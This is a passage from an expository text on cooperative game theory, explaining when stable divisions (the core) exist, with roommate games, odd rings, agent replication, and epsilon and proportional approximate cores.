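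Crowding has the same role in Shubik and Wooders's example as capacity has in the van example. Without crowding, a town of s people would have a total utility of 16s², or an average of 16s, which rises with every person added. Nine people in one town could then have 144 each, while any eight who left could have only 128 each.

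## Groups of two: odd numbers and duplicated agents

In the *roommate game with payments*, any two members of one population may pair up. A pair's earnings depend on who is in it, the partners split the money as they like, and anyone who stays single earns 0. Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Matching Games*, describe tennis players who choose partners for a doubles tournament after estimating the prize money each pair would win. A larger group earns only what its members can earn in pairs or alone, so a division is stable if no pair or single person blocks it.

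The game of Ann, Ben and Carla is the simplest example. *On Human Capital and Team Stability* (Chiappori, Galichon and Salanié, 2019) gives an example with three different people, A, B and C. A and B earn 6 together, A and C earn 8, and B and C earn 5. The best partition pairs A with C. B then has nothing and will accept any positive amount, so A could keep almost 6 by switching to B, and C could keep almost 5. A and C would need 11 between them for both to turn B down, but they have only 8. The other two pairs fall even further short.

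| Pair that forms | Earns | Single person | Needs to turn that person down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8 | B | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| A and B | 6 | C | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| B and C | 5 | A | 6 + 8 = 14 |

If all three pairs work half-time, they earn (6 + 8 + 5)/2 = 9.5. Payments of 4.5 to A, 1.5 to B and 3.5 to C give each pair what it could earn and total 9.5, so the fractional value is 9.5. This exceeds the partition value of 8, so the core is empty.

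By the earlier test for three agents, the core is empty exactly when the best pair earns less than the other two pairs combined. Here 8 is less than 11, so the core is empty, and small changes in the three numbers would not alter this. Adding a fourth agent, D, makes the population even but does not necessarily help. If D earns less than 1.5 with each of the others, the best partition earns less than 9.5, while the payments above, with nothing for D, still satisfy every pair. The core remains empty in that case.

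Now suppose that there are two copies of each person, and that two people of the same type earn 2 together. The six people can form the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C, and earn 19 in total. Paying each A 4.5, each B 1.5 and each C 3.5 uses up the 19, and no pair can earn more on its own than its members are paid.

The choice of 2 as a same-type pair's earnings is arbitrary. A stable division exists whatever that number is, though different pairs may form. If a same-type pair earns 4, the best plan is two A–C pairs and one B–B pair, which earn 20 in total, and paying each A 4.5, each B 2 and each C 3.5 is stable. If a same-type pair earns more than 8, everyone pairs with their own copy.

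### Half weights and odd rings

In plans that divide people's time among pairs, the only fraction we need to consider is one half. Michel Balinski proved this in 1965. It also follows from two earlier results, that a minimal balanced collection has only one possible set of weights and that it has no more groups than agents.

Take a minimal balanced collection of pairs and single people, and draw a line between the members of each pair. Consider a connected cluster of k people, where k is at least 3. If someone in the cluster belonged to only one group, that group would be a pair with weight 1. The partner could not belong to any other group, so the cluster would contain only those two people. Everyone in the cluster therefore belongs to at least two groups, for a total of at least 2k memberships. But the cluster has at most k groups, and none has more than two members. So it consists of exactly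 k pairs, with each person in two of them, and the lines form a ring.

Each person's two weights add up to 1, so the weights around the ring alternate between some number t and 1 − t. In a ring with an even number of people, any t between 0 and 1 works, which contradicts the uniqueness of the weights. In a ring with an odd number, the first and last weights are both t and belong to the same person, so t = 1/2 and every weight is 1/2. A minimal collection therefore contains only full-time pairs, single people, and odd rings in which everyone splits their time equally between two neighbours.

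The core is thus empty exactly when some plan with odd rings earns more than every partition. *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Cooperative Matching Games in Polynomial Time* (2018) gives an example with five people in a ring, where only neighbours can work together. The two pairs that include one particular person earn 2 each, and the other three pairs earn 1 each. The best partition earns 3, but the ring earns 3.5 if everyone works half-time with each neighbour, so no division is stable.

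Two odd rings can leave the core empty even when the population is even. Suppose that six people form two separate rings of three, and that any two members of the same ring earn 1. One person in each ring stays single, so the best partition earns 2, while the fractional value is 3. If one pair with a member from each ring could also earn 1, all six could pair off and take 1/2 each. Ito, Kakimura and colleagues study such repairs in *Efficient Stabilization of Cooperative Matching Games* (2016), for games where every permitted pair earns 1. They prove that permitting more pairs cannot make the core non-empty if the population is odd and the best fractional plan already keeps everyone fully busy, as it does with a single ring of three.

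A list of permitted pairs contains no odd ring exactly when the people can be divided into two sides so that every pair has one member from each. If each pair in an odd ring gets weight one half, every member's weights add up to one, but no selection of those pairs partitions the members. The two-sided lists of the assignment games are therefore the only lists of pairs that guarantee a stable division.

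Eriksson and Karlander (2001), in *Stable outcomes of the roommate game with transferable utility*, used the Bondareva–Shapley condition to characterize stable outcomes by "forbidden minors", structures that the game must not contain. Since a balanced collection of pairs can be worth more than every partition only if it includes an odd ring, any structure that leaves the core empty must contain one. Odd rings can also prevent stable pairings in the original roommate problem of David Gale and Lloyd Shapley (1962), in which people rank possible partners and cannot pay one another. According to Garrido-Lucero and Laraki (2025), in *General Matching Games*, Jimmy Tan showed in 1991 that what he called odd parties are the reason a stable pairing can fail to exist in that problem.

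### The associated two-sided market

Chiappori, Galichon and Salanié derive the half weights by turning the roommate game into a two-sided market. A, B and C each get a copy, and originals can pair only with copies of other people, for half the usual earnings. One optimal matching pairs A with the copy of C, C with the copy of B, and B with the copy of A. It earns 4 + 2.5 + 3 = 9.5, which is the fractional value of the original game.

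The three real people cannot carry out this plan. If A works with C, then C works with A, so a real pairing that matches A with the copy of C must also match C with the copy of A. Chiappori and colleagues call this the *symmetry constraint*. The plan breaks it by matching C with the copy of B. Swapping originals and copies gives a mirror-image plan that also earns 9.5 and also breaks the constraint. The average of the two plans is symmetric, but it consists of three half-time pairs. No lottery over real pairings can produce it, because every real pairing of three people leaves someone single, while in the average everyone is fully occupied.

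In every roommate game, the two-sided market has the same value as the best fractional plan. Given any division of people's time among pairs, we can replace each pair with two half-value pairs, each joining one partner to the copy of the other, and earnings stay the same. Conversely, averaging any two-sided plan with its mirror image gives a fractional plan with the same earnings. A two-sided market always has a best plan made of whole pairs, as the section on permitted groups showed. After averaging, a pair has weight 1 if that plan includes it in both directions, 1/2 if only in one, and 0 if in neither. *The core is therefore non-empty exactly when some best plan made of whole pairs in the two-sided market satisfies the symmetry constraint.* If none does, the constraint lowers total earnings by the gap between the fractional value and the partition value.

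Chiappori and colleagues believed the link to two-sided markets was new. Shioura (2017), in *On the Partnership Formation Problem*, points out that Péter Biró, Walter Kern and Daniël Paulusma had used a similar market in 2012. Benedek and colleagues trace the duplication technique to 1975 work by George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter. The results on types in the next two subsections are original to the 2019 paper.

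### An even number of every type

Chiappori and colleagues prove that if every type has an even number of members, the roommate game has a stable division, whatever the pairs earn. They first halve the population. By the averaging argument, the halved population has a best fractional plan in which every number of pairs is a multiple of 1/2. A person may pair with their own copy in this plan, since that stands for two people of the same type in the full population. Doubling the plan gives whole numbers of pairs, which the full population can form. The doubled plan earns twice the fractional value of the halved population, which is the fractional value of the full one. The partition value therefore equals the fractional value, and the core is non-empty.

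The same construction also gives the payments. Split each type into two equal halves, call them left and right, and for the moment allow only pairs with one member from each side. This is an ordinary two-sided market, so it has a stable division. With two copies each of A, B and C, one such division is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

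Under the first two rows, no left–right pair can do better. But if any two people may pair, the right A and the right C can leave, since they receive 5 together and could earn 8. Paying everyone the average for their type fixes this. Before averaging, the left A and the right C receive at least 8 together, and so do the right A and the left C. The average payments for A and C add up to half of these two sums combined, so they also come to at least 8. The same argument works for any two types. Averaging leaves the total payout unchanged, so the six can still cover it.

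Duplicating the agents also makes it possible to join two copies of a ring of three into one ring of six, A–B–C–A–B–C. Taking every second pair around this ring puts each agent in exactly one pair.

Having an even number of each type of agent is sufficient for a non-empty core, but not necessary. In the 6, 8, 5 example, adding a second copy of any one person is enough. With two As, one B and one C, the pairs A–B and A–C earn 14 in total, and paying each A 4, B 2 and C 4 is stable.

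### Removing one person per type

If some types have an odd number of members, one member of each such type can leave, and the even-population theorem then guarantees a stable division for those who remain. Chiappori and colleagues show that compensating the people who leave costs at most the number of types times the earnings of the best pair. Nobody could keep more than the best pair's earnings by joining a partner, so paying that amount to each person who leaves is enough to keep them from coming back.

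The bound does not depend on the size of the population. With 1,001 people of each of the types A, B and C, removing one of each leaves 3,000 people, who earn 9,500. The bound on the compensation is 3 × 8 = 24, less than 0.01 per head. It costs only 9.5 to pay the three who leave the same as others of their type. In this case, removing one B and paying them 1.5 is enough. The others can form 500 A–B pairs, 501 A–C pairs and 500 B–C pairs, and everyone who remains receives the same as in the six-person example.

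The guarantee is much less useful in small populations. With one each of A, B and C, the rule removes everyone, and the bound of 24 is three times what the best pair earns. Removing B and paying 1.5 would again be enough, but the theorem does not give such cheaper repairs. Who leaves also matters, because removing an agent can empty the core. In a six-person example from Benedek and colleagues, the partition value and the fractional value are both 7, so the core is non-empty. Without one of the six, the partition value falls to 5 but the fractional value only to 5.5, so the core is empty.

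The compensation has to be funded. Chiappori, Galichon and Salanié (2014) note in an earlier version of *The Roommate Problem Is More Stable Than You Think* that an equal tax on everyone would work, because nobody can avoid it by changing partners or staying single. A tax on pairs alone makes pairing less attractive, and some people whom the planner wanted to keep might prefer to leave and collect the compensation. The paper leaves open whether a stable outcome with a balanced budget exists in that case.

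### Rare skills

These results assume that the population consists of finitely many types whose members are perfect substitutes, and that productive groups have two members. The theorems still hold if the two partners have different roles, as a pilot and a copilot do, provided each pair's earnings are taken from the better way to assign the roles. Chiappori and colleagues conjecture that duplication also works for larger teams. They leave open whether it helps when partners cannot pay each other.

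The results on large populations hold only when there are many people of each type. If everyone is their own type, the number of types grows with the population, and the bound on the cost per head does not shrink. Chiappori and colleagues therefore expect medical practices with many doctors in similar specialties to be fairly stable, and they expect instability to persist where people have no close substitutes. Their examples are a doctor who is the only available expert on a disease, partnerships that depend on rare leadership skills, and sports teams with several superstars. They know of no systematic evidence for these predictions, only casual observation.

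Among pairs, however, a rare skill does not by itself empty the core. If every pair that earns anything includes the same star, the market is two-sided, with the star alone on one side, so a stable division always exists. The core can be empty when the others can also earn something without the star. Suppose a star earns 10 with either of two assistants, who would earn 1 with each other. The core is empty, but the fractional value of 10.5 is only 0.5 above the partition value of 10. If all three are stars and any two of them earn 10, the game is that of Ann, Ben and Carla with every amount multiplied by ten, and the gap grows to 5. These examples fit the prediction about teams with several superstars better than the one about partnerships that depend on a single leader.

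## Copies of every agent when groups differ in size

Two copies of every agent are enough for a stable division when people work in pairs. Copying the agents also works for larger teams, but the number of copies needed depends on which teams are possible and can be far larger than the size of any team. Wooders's example of cooks and helpers is a simple case with teams of different sizes.

### Leftover cooks and scarce helpers

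In her example, a cake worth $10 takes either one cook and two helpers or four cooks, and a lone helper earns $1. Suppose there are eight cooks and the number of helpers varies. The table compares the most everyone can earn together with the total needed for a stable division in which people of the same type receive the same pay.

| Helpers | Best teams | Earn | Need | Cook's pay | Helper's pay |
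|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 teams of four cooks | $20 | $20 | $2.50 | – |
| 2 | 2 teams of four cooks, 2 lone helpers | $22 | $27.50 | core empty | core empty |
| 8 | 4 mixed teams, 1 team of four cooks | $50 | $50 | $2.50 | $3.75 |
| 14 | 7 mixed teams, 1 idle cook | $70 | $72.50 | core empty | core empty |
| 16 | 8 mixed teams | $80 | $80 | $2.50 to $8 | $3.75 to $1 |
| 17 | 8 mixed teams, 1 lone helper | $81 | $81 | $8 | $1 |

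With 17 helpers, one of them bakes cookies alone for $1 and would replace any helper who gets more. Every helper therefore receives $1, and each cook keeps $8. With eight helpers, four cooks have to work without helpers and earn $2.50 each. No cook can then get more than $2.50, so the two helpers in a mixed team share the other $7.50. With exactly 16 helpers, a cook must get at least the $2.50 each cook would earn in a team of four cooks, and a helper must get at least $1. Any split within these limits is stable.

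A group of only helpers always has a stable division, with $1 each, as Wooders notes. If there are at least four cooks, at least two helpers and fewer than two helpers per cook, the core is non-empty only when the helpers divide evenly into pairs and the cooks who don't work with a pair divide evenly into teams of four. With eight cooks and between 2 and 15 helpers, this happens only when there are eight helpers. In the other cases, some cooks or helpers are left over and cannot earn what others of their type receive, so they offer to work for less.

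Wooders proves a "weak law of scarcity" that generalizes the link between pay and scarcity in this example. It applies to populations in which every type has more members than the largest useful team has. Take two such populations, each with a stable division. The same kinds of team are possible in both, so the first population's pay rates would also satisfy every team in the second. Paying the second population at those rates must therefore cost at least as much as its own stable pay, which is the lowest total that satisfies every team. The same holds with the populations exchanged. Together, the two inequalities show that if only the number of helpers rises, their pay cannot rise. Here it falls from $3.75 to $1 as their number grows from 8 to 17.

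Copying every agent the right number of times removes the leftovers. Five cooks and three helpers can earn $21 but need $23.75 for a non-empty core, because the best fractional plan uses 3/2 of a mixed team and 7/8 of a team of four cooks. With eight copies of each agent, the plan becomes 12 mixed teams and 7 teams of cooks, which together employ all 40 cooks and 24 helpers. No smaller number of copies works, even though no team has more than four members. Eight copies are also enough for any other mix of cooks and helpers, whatever the teams earn, because the weights in every minimal balanced collection of these teams are multiples of 1/8.

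### The replication theorem

Wooders's general result applies when group sizes are effectively bounded, meaning that for some number B, any group with more than B members earns no more than its members could earn by splitting into groups of at most B. For the cooks and helpers, B is 4. Under this condition, *every population has a positive whole number r such that the core is non-empty whenever the number of copies of the population is a multiple of r*. The proof has four steps.

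1. Copy the population until every type in it has more than B members. Every group that matters now fits inside this starting population, and further copying makes no new kind of small group possible.
2. List the minimal balanced collections of profiles for the starting population. There are finitely many, and their weights are rational numbers. Choose a whole number q that is a multiple of all the denominators.
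3. One of these collections earns the fractional value of the starting population. Multiplying its weights by q gives whole numbers of groups, which together contain everyone in q copies of that population exactly once. The q copies can therefore earn q times the fractional value.
4. By duality, some payments add up to the fractional value and give every group in the starting population at least what it earns. Pay every copy of an agent the same amount. By the third step, the q copies can afford this. If a group could block, some part of it with at most B members could block too. But a group with the same make-up exists in the starting population, where it already receives at least what it earns.

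The same argument works for any multiple of q. The number r is q times the number of copies made in the first step.

The first step matters because copying can create new teams. A single cook can't form a team of four, so without this step the proof would imply that any number of cooks has a stable division. If we start with five cooks instead, the team of four gets a weight of 5/4, so q is 4 and r is 20. Four cooks already have a stable division, so the proof's r is not always the smallest that works.

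The proof chooses r based on which groups are possible, not on what they earn, so the same r works for every value function with the same list of useful groups. Wooders writes that Kaneko and Wooders proved a version of this in 1982 for lists of permitted groups. If the list is finite and every group on it fits into the population, then enough copies of every agent make the list strongly balanced, so the core is non-empty for every choice of earnings. Few lists are strongly balanced when the population has only one agent of each type.

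If the core is non-empty and each type has more agents than the largest useful group, adding copies of every agent does not change which payments to each type are stable. With 8 cooks and 16 helpers, or any multiple of those numbers, a cook's pay can be anything from $2.50 to $8.

The theorem does not cover populations between the multiples of r. Wooders (2010), in *Cores of many-player games; nonemptiness and equal treatment*, restates it using the number of copies at which earnings per copy are highest. The core can be non-empty between the multiples of that number, although the paper states that leftover players empty it there. For example, if the only productive groups are the groups of three and five identical people considered earlier, who earn 1 per member, then three copies of one person have a stable division, and so do five and eight, which are not multiples of three. In general,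 if the core is non-empty for two numbers of copies and all useful groups fit into each population, it is also non-empty for their sum, because the two populations can operate separately.

Bounded group sizes are essential. In another of Wooders's examples, a group among k identical people earns k if it contains at least two thirds of them and nothing if it contains at most a third. Between these limits, its earnings rise linearly with its size. All k people together earn k, or 1 each, but if k is at least 3, any k − 1 of them also earn k, so the core is empty. Copying the people does not help, because the size a group needs to earn k grows in proportion to the population.

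### Five types that need five copies

Suppose there are five types of agent, with one agent of each, and the productive groups are 12, 13, 145, 234 and 235. Each group earns 1 per member, and an agent alone earns 0. Any two of these groups share a member, so only one can form, and the five agents earn at most 3 in total.

Only one set of weights keeps all five agents fully busy. Let c be the weight of 145. Agents 4 and 5 must each spend the rest of their time in 234 and 235 respectively, so these groups have weight 1 − c. Agents 2 and 3 both belong to 234 and 235, which leaves each of them 2c − 1 for the pair with agent 1. Agent 1 is in both pairs and in 145, so 2(2c − 1) + c = 1, and c = 3/5. The weights are

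| Group | 12 | 13 | 145 | 234 | 235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

This plan earns 1 per agent, the most any plan can earn, so the fractional value is 5. With k copies of every agent, the fractional value is 5k, and a partition earns that much only if every agent works in a productive group. The same equations then require k/5 groups of type 12, so k must be a multiple of 5.

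| Copies | Agents | Earn | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 28 | 30 |

Five copies of every agent can form nine groups that include everyone: one each of 12 and 13, three of 145, and two each of 234 and 235. With six copies, at least two agents are idle again. The core is empty whenever the number of copies is not a multiple of five, however large the population.

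Removing a productive group can make the core non-empty. With three copies of every agent, the best plan leaves one agent of type 2 idle and earns 14. If a pair of agents of types 1 and 2 can no longer earn anything, the 14 can be divided stably by paying each agent of types 1 to 5 amounts of 1/3, 0, 5/3, 4/3 and 4/3, respectively. If the pair can earn 2, it blocks this division, because its members receive only 1/3 together.

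The number of copies needed therefore depends on which groups earn enough to matter. If only 12, 13 and 234 earn anything, the best plan gives each half weight, and two copies are enough. If only 13, 145, 234 and 235 earn anything, the weights are multiples of 1/3, and three copies are enough. Across all selections of the five groups, the only denominators are 1, 2, 3 and 5. Thirty copies are therefore enough whatever the five groups earn, and no smaller number is enough for all earnings.

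### No single number works for teams of three

For pairs, the only fraction needed is one half, so two copies of every agent are enough to make the core non-empty for every list of pairs and all earnings. No single number of copies is enough for every list of teams of up to three and all earnings.

This follows from a result about hypergraphs, the lists of groups used earlier. Suppose that each group on a list earns 1. The fractional value is then the list's *fractional covering number*, the smallest total payment that gives every group at least 1. Chung, Füredi and colleagues (1988), in *On the Fractional Covering Number of Hypergraphs*, prove that with groups of at most three, its fractional part can be any rational number from 0 up to but not including 1. (The abstract says that every rational number of at least 1 is itself a covering number of such a list, but this cannot be right, since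 the paper also shows that the two smallest values are 1 and 4/3.)

Suppose the fractional value is p/q in lowest terms. With k copies of every agent it is kp/q, but whole groups earning 1 each have a whole-number total. The two can be equal only if k is a multiple of q. Since q can be any whole number, no number of copies works for every list of groups with at most three members. In the five-type example, the fractional value is 9/5 if every group earns 1 instead of 1 per member, so the number of copies must again be a multiple of five.

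One construction by Chung and colleagues shows how large denominators arise. It arranges the types in a chain of steps, with two types at each step and one agent of each type. The two agents at one step can form a team of three with either agent at the next step, and the two agents at the last step can form a pair. Each team earns 1 per member.

With four steps, the plan that keeps everyone busy gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the two teams that start at the first step. An agent at the second step has half their time left and gives 1/4 to each of the two teams that lead to the third step. An agent at the third step has 3/4 left and gives 3/8 to each of the next two teams. The final pair gets 5/8. The denominator doubles with every extra step, so four types need two copies of every agent, six need four, eight need eight, and 22 need 1,024, although no team has more than three members.

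For a list of m groups with at most three members each, the denominator of the covering number is at most 3^(m/2), and in this chain it reaches about 2^(m/2). Chung and colleagues asked whether it could grow faster for a different list.

The numbers can be even larger when there is no limit on group size. Suppose D copies of a population, with one agent of each type, are divided into whole groups that contain no two copies of the same agent. Some of these divisions combine divisions of fewer copies, and the rest are indecomposable. The five-type example gives an indecomposable division of five copies. Alon and Vũ (2002), in *Anti-Hadamard matrices, coin weighing, threshold gates and indecomposable hypergraphs*, proved that with n types, the largest D with an indecomposable division grows roughly as n^(n/2). They note that game theory prompted the question, and their result improves on earlier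 estimates by Shapley and others.

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the largest D for one to eight types as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 18 and 38, and marks the last three values as conjectures. The five-type example therefore has the largest D possible for a single collection of groups among five agents.

### The cloning conjecture for larger teams

Chiappori and colleagues conjectured that "cloning" the agents, which works for pairs, could also work for matches with more than two partners. They did not say how many clones this would take, and whether the conjecture is true depends on that number.

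An even number of agents of every type does not guarantee a non-empty core. For example, the core is empty for four identical people who can earn money only in teams of three. Making as many copies of every agent as the largest team has members is also not enough, because the five-type example has teams of at most three people but no stable division with three copies. The result of Chung and colleagues implies that no number of copies that depends only on team size always works.

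If the number of copies may depend on the whole list of possible teams, the conjecture is true, because it follows from the replication theorem that Kaneko and Wooders had published decades earlier.

The proof for pairs does not extend to larger teams because it turns the population into a two-sided market, which always has a best plan made of whole pairs. The counterpart for teams of three is a three-sided market, where each team takes one member from each side, and this may have no best plan made of whole teams. Suppose the sides are A, B and C, with two agents each, and the productive teams are A1–B1–C2, A1–B2–C1, A2–B1–C1 and A2–B2–C2, which earn 3 each. Any two of these teams share a member, so only one can form, and the six agents earn 3. If all four teams work half-time, every agent is fully employed and the total is 6, so the core is empty.

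## Nearly stable divisions and agents who can be divided

Copying every agent the right number of times gives an exactly stable division, but a real population rarely has the right numbers. In a large population, the shortfall per person is often tiny. Suppose that any four people can earn 10 together, that larger groups can do no better than split into such teams, and that there are 1,003 people. They form 250 teams and earn 2,500, leaving three people idle. A stable division has to give people at least 2.50 on average, which takes 2,507.50, so the core is empty. But if the 1,003 people share the 2,500 equally, each gets about 2.4925. Four people who leave can raise their total only from about 9.97 to 10, a gain of less than 0.01 each.

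The *epsilon-core* contains the divisions that no group can beat by more than a small amount ε per member. A division x belongs to it if the agents can afford x and

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S| for every group S,

where |S| is the number of members of S. With ε = 0, this is the core. Shapley and Shubik introduced the idea in 1966 in their work on markets. One can read ε as what it costs each person to organise a new group, and Kovalenkov and Wooders give such costs as a reason to study approximate cores.

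A short calculation gives the smallest ε that works. If we add ε to everyone's payment, the condition above becomes the ordinary condition that every group receives at least what it can earn, and the total payment rises by ε for each of the n agents. Such payments exist only if their total is at least the fractional value. The smallest workable amount is therefore

ε = (fractional value − partition value) / n.

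For the 1,003 people, this is 7.50/1,003, or about 0.0075. For Ann, Ben and Carla, it is 0.5/3 = 1/6.

Shapley and Shubik also defined a *strong* epsilon-core, which limits a group's total gain to ε, whatever the group's size. This limit does not become easier to meet as the population grows. Groups of 1,000 people can earn 2,500 but receive 2,492.52 on average, so at least one such group can gain 7.48 by leaving. In larger populations with three people left over, this gain approaches 7.50. If only single teams of four could object, the largest gain under equal division would be 0.03. Wooders proves that if large groups cannot object, large populations have a non-empty strong epsilon-core, provided that every type is numerous and everyone can earn something alone.

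The *epsilon-remainder core* of Kovalenkov and Wooders instead sets aside a fraction ε of the agents and requires the division to be stable only among the rest. Paying 2.50 to each of the 1,000 people in teams and nothing to the other three qualifies, because the three are only 0.3% of the population. They would still object, since any of them would replace a team member for less than 2.50. To satisfy them, the 1,000 can each give up about 0.0075, which is enough to pay the three the same as everyone else.

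Such a tax works only if people's earnings do not grow with the population. Kovalenkov and Wooders give an example with 2m + 1 people in which each pair earns 2m. When m is 50, 101 people form 50 pairs and earn 5,000 in total. Stability requires 50 each, or 5,050 in total, so the shortfall is 50, or almost 0.50 per head. For any m, only one person is left over, but the shortfall per head stays between 1/3 and 1/2.

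### Why large populations come close

Wooders proved in 1983 that a population becomes nearly stable when it is copied enough times, if the game is superadditive and earnings per head are bounded. For every positive ε, the ε-core is non-empty for all sufficiently large numbers of copies, not only for multiples of some number. Her theorem also covers games without transferable utility if they also satisfy a convexity condition.

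With transferable utility, let L be the highest earnings per copy that the population can reach or approach with any number of copies.

1. No fractional plan earns more than L per copy, because with enough copies of the population, whole groups can carry out a best one.
2. Actual earnings per copy approach L. If ten copies come close to L, any larger number can split into blocks of ten with at most nine copies left over, and the effect of those nine on the average vanishes as the number grows.

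Actual earnings and the fractional value, both measured per copy, therefore approach the same number, so the gap per head shrinks to zero.

If useful groups have a maximum size, the total gap is bounded too. The linear programme for the fractional value has one equation per type, so some best plan uses no more kinds of group than there are types. Rounding each weight down to a whole number gives groups that the population can form, and loses less than one group of each kind. *The gap is therefore at most the number of types times the most that any useful group can earn*, however many people there are. With a single type and teams that earn 10, the bound is 10, and the actual gap for 1,003 people is 7.50. Any population of at least 750 is within one cent per person of being stable.

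The same holds for the five types whose core is empty unless the number of copies is a multiple of five. Their gap never exceeds 2, so an ε of 0.004 is enough with 500 or more agents.

Kovalenkov and Wooders bound the number of types, the size of the groups that matter and earnings per head. They prove that these bounds and ε determine a population size above which every transferable-utility game within the bounds has a non-empty epsilon-core. This version does not depend on copying a fixed population.

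Agents of the same type need only be close substitutes. In one of their examples, a firm can hire up to three workers, and the group earns the sum of its members' productivities. Workers' productivities range from 0 to 1 and firms' from 1 to 2, and no two people need to be alike. Sorting everyone into productivity bands of width 0.01 gives 200 bands, and replacing a person with someone from the same band changes a group's earnings by at most 0.01. For any ε above 0.01, every sufficiently large population of firms and workers then has a non-empty ε-core.

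### Small group effectiveness

These results assume that small groups can earn all, or almost all, of what large ones can. Wooders calls the general condition *small group effectiveness*. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a size B such that any population can split into groups of at most B people and lose no more than ε per head.

Small group effectiveness allows larger groups to keep doing better at every size, as long as the extra gains per head become negligible. If a shared computer costs 1 and gives each user a gain of 1, a single group of everyone is always best. But splitting into groups of 100 that each buy their own computer adds at most 0.01 per head to the cost. The public good for which a group of s people earns s² violates the condition, because splitting up loses more per head as the population grows. The core of that game is still non-empty, so the condition, though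 sufficient for near-stability, is not necessary.

Under small group effectiveness, every sufficiently large population has a non-empty epsilon-core, whatever its mix of types. Wooders proves that small group effectiveness implies the weaker condition of bounded earnings per head, and that the two are equivalent if there are finitely many types and each type present makes up at least some fixed share of the population.

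Without that minimum share, a few scarce people can keep a large population unstable. An example by Wooders and William Zame resembles the game of Ann, Ben and Carla, with a crowd in place of each person. It has three types of scarce agent, which we can call specialists, and a fourth type, workers. A group of k specialists from each of two types and k² workers earns k². With ten specialists of each type and 200 workers, the best plan is one group of 20 specialists and 100 workers, which earns 100. If each of the three pairs of specialist types could form such a group half-time, the groups would earn 150 in total, so the 230 people are 50 short of that total, or about 0.22 each.

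With k specialists of each type and 2k² workers, the specialists' share of the population falls towards zero as k grows. The required ε rises towards 1/4, even though earnings per head stay below 1. Copying the population, which keeps the proportions of the types fixed, does help. With two copies of the 230 people, 40 specialists and all 400 workers can form one group and earn 400, and paying each worker 1 is stable.

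Wooders shows that small group effectiveness is equivalent to *small group negligibility*, the condition that adding a vanishing share of agents cannot noticeably change earnings per head. The example with specialists violates this condition, because 200 workers earn nothing without them.

A single person may still add a large amount, provided this happens rarely. In another of Wooders's examples, all agents are identical. Groups of one or ten earn 1 per member, groups of 100 earn 1.1 per member, groups of 10,000 earn 1.11 per member, and so on. The 100th person to arrive raises total earnings by 11, the 10,000th by 111 and the millionth by 1,111. But earnings per head never exceed 1.112, and groups of 10,000 already earn almost that much.

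Small group effectiveness also limits how unequal the payments can be. With 1,003 people in teams of four and ε = 0.01, one person can receive 5.02 while everyone else receives 2.49. But Wooders proves that if ε is small enough and the population is large enough, most members of any abundant type receive close to their type's average.

This can fail without small group effectiveness, even when the core is non-empty. Suppose there is one owner and many workers, and a group earns 1 per member if it includes the owner and at least one worker, and nothing otherwise. The core then contains divisions in which the workers' pay is spread evenly from almost 0 to 1 and the owner gets the rest. No worker can object to being paid less than another, because no group earns anything without the owner.

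### Groups that need a share of the population

In Wooders's example from the previous section, two thirds of the people can earn as much as the whole population. Suppose there are 300 people. Together they can earn 300, but any 200 of them can also earn 300, or 1.50 each. The fractional value is therefore 450, and the required ε is 150/300 = 0.50. With three million people, ε is still 0.50 because the shortfall grows in proportion to the population.

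The equivalence between bounded earnings and small group effectiveness assumes that a group's value depends only on its members. This example has only one type, and no group earns more than 1.50 per member, but the equivalence doesn't apply because a group's value also depends on how many other people there are. A group of 200 earns 300 in a population of 300 and nothing in a population of 600.

Kovalenkov and Wooders give a similar example about voting. Among 3m people, any group of at least 2m can win and collect 2m, and smaller groups get nothing. They show that an ε of 1/7 is too small at every population size. A winning group of exactly 2m earns 1 per member, so a stable division would have to give everyone 1, for a total of 3m. Only 2m is available, which leaves a shortfall of 1/3 per person, so the smallest ε that works is 1/3. Their theorem about the epsilon-core assumes both bounded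 earnings and small group effectiveness, which are separate requirements when a group's value may depend on the whole population.

### Proportions and subsidies

One can also measure how far a game is from stability by proportion. A division is in the *γ-approximate core* if every group receives at least a proportion γ of what it could earn. To find the best possible γ, take the cheapest payments that satisfy every group. They add up to the fractional value. If we scale them all down until they add up to the partition value, the agents can afford them, and every group still receives at least

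γ = partition value / fractional value

of its earnings. No division guarantees a higher proportion, because scaling it back up would satisfy every group for less than the fractional value.

For Ann, Ben and Carla, γ is 2/3, and no game in which people work in pairs has a lower γ. Vazirani (2021), in *The General Graph Matching Game*, proves this by starting from a best fractional plan made of full-time pairs and odd rings of half-time pairs. In a ring of 2k + 1 people, leaving out any one person lets the others form k pairs around the ring. Averaged over everyone who could be left out, these pairs earn 2k/(2k + 1) of what the half-time plan earns, so the best choice earns at least that much. This fraction is smallest for a ring of three, where it is 2/3. If the network of possible pairs has no odd ring shorter than five, the guarantee is 4/5.

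Vazirani's division reduces payments only for members of the odd rings and pays everyone else in full. No group can increase its income by a factor of more than 3/2 by leaving. This guarantee holds at every population size, whereas the epsilon-core becomes easier to reach as each type gains members. A thousand separate trios like Ann, Ben and Carla, with no earnings across trios, would still have γ = 2/3 and ε = 1/6.

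A similar result holds for sharing costs in an *edge cover game*, where each agent controls a point in a network and a group pays for the cheapest set of links that touches all its members. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2023) prove in *Approximate Core Allocations for Edge Cover Games* that the agents can always be charged at least three quarters of the total cost without any group paying more than it would alone. The guaranteed share is ℓ/(ℓ + 1), where ℓ is the length of the shortest odd ring in the network.

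The three parcels that travel in vans for two are an example of a ring of three. Acceptable charges cover 1.5 of the cost of 2, or three quarters. If we count savings, the three people have 1 of the 1.5 they need, or two thirds. The proportion therefore depends on whether we count costs or savings, but the shortfall is 0.5 either way.

That missing amount is the smallest subsidy with which an outsider could make a division stable. Yoram Bachrach and co-authors named it the *cost of stability*. Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, prove for cost-sharing games with an empty core that the subsidy, the per-head ε and the best proportion all determine one another. When agents share earnings instead,

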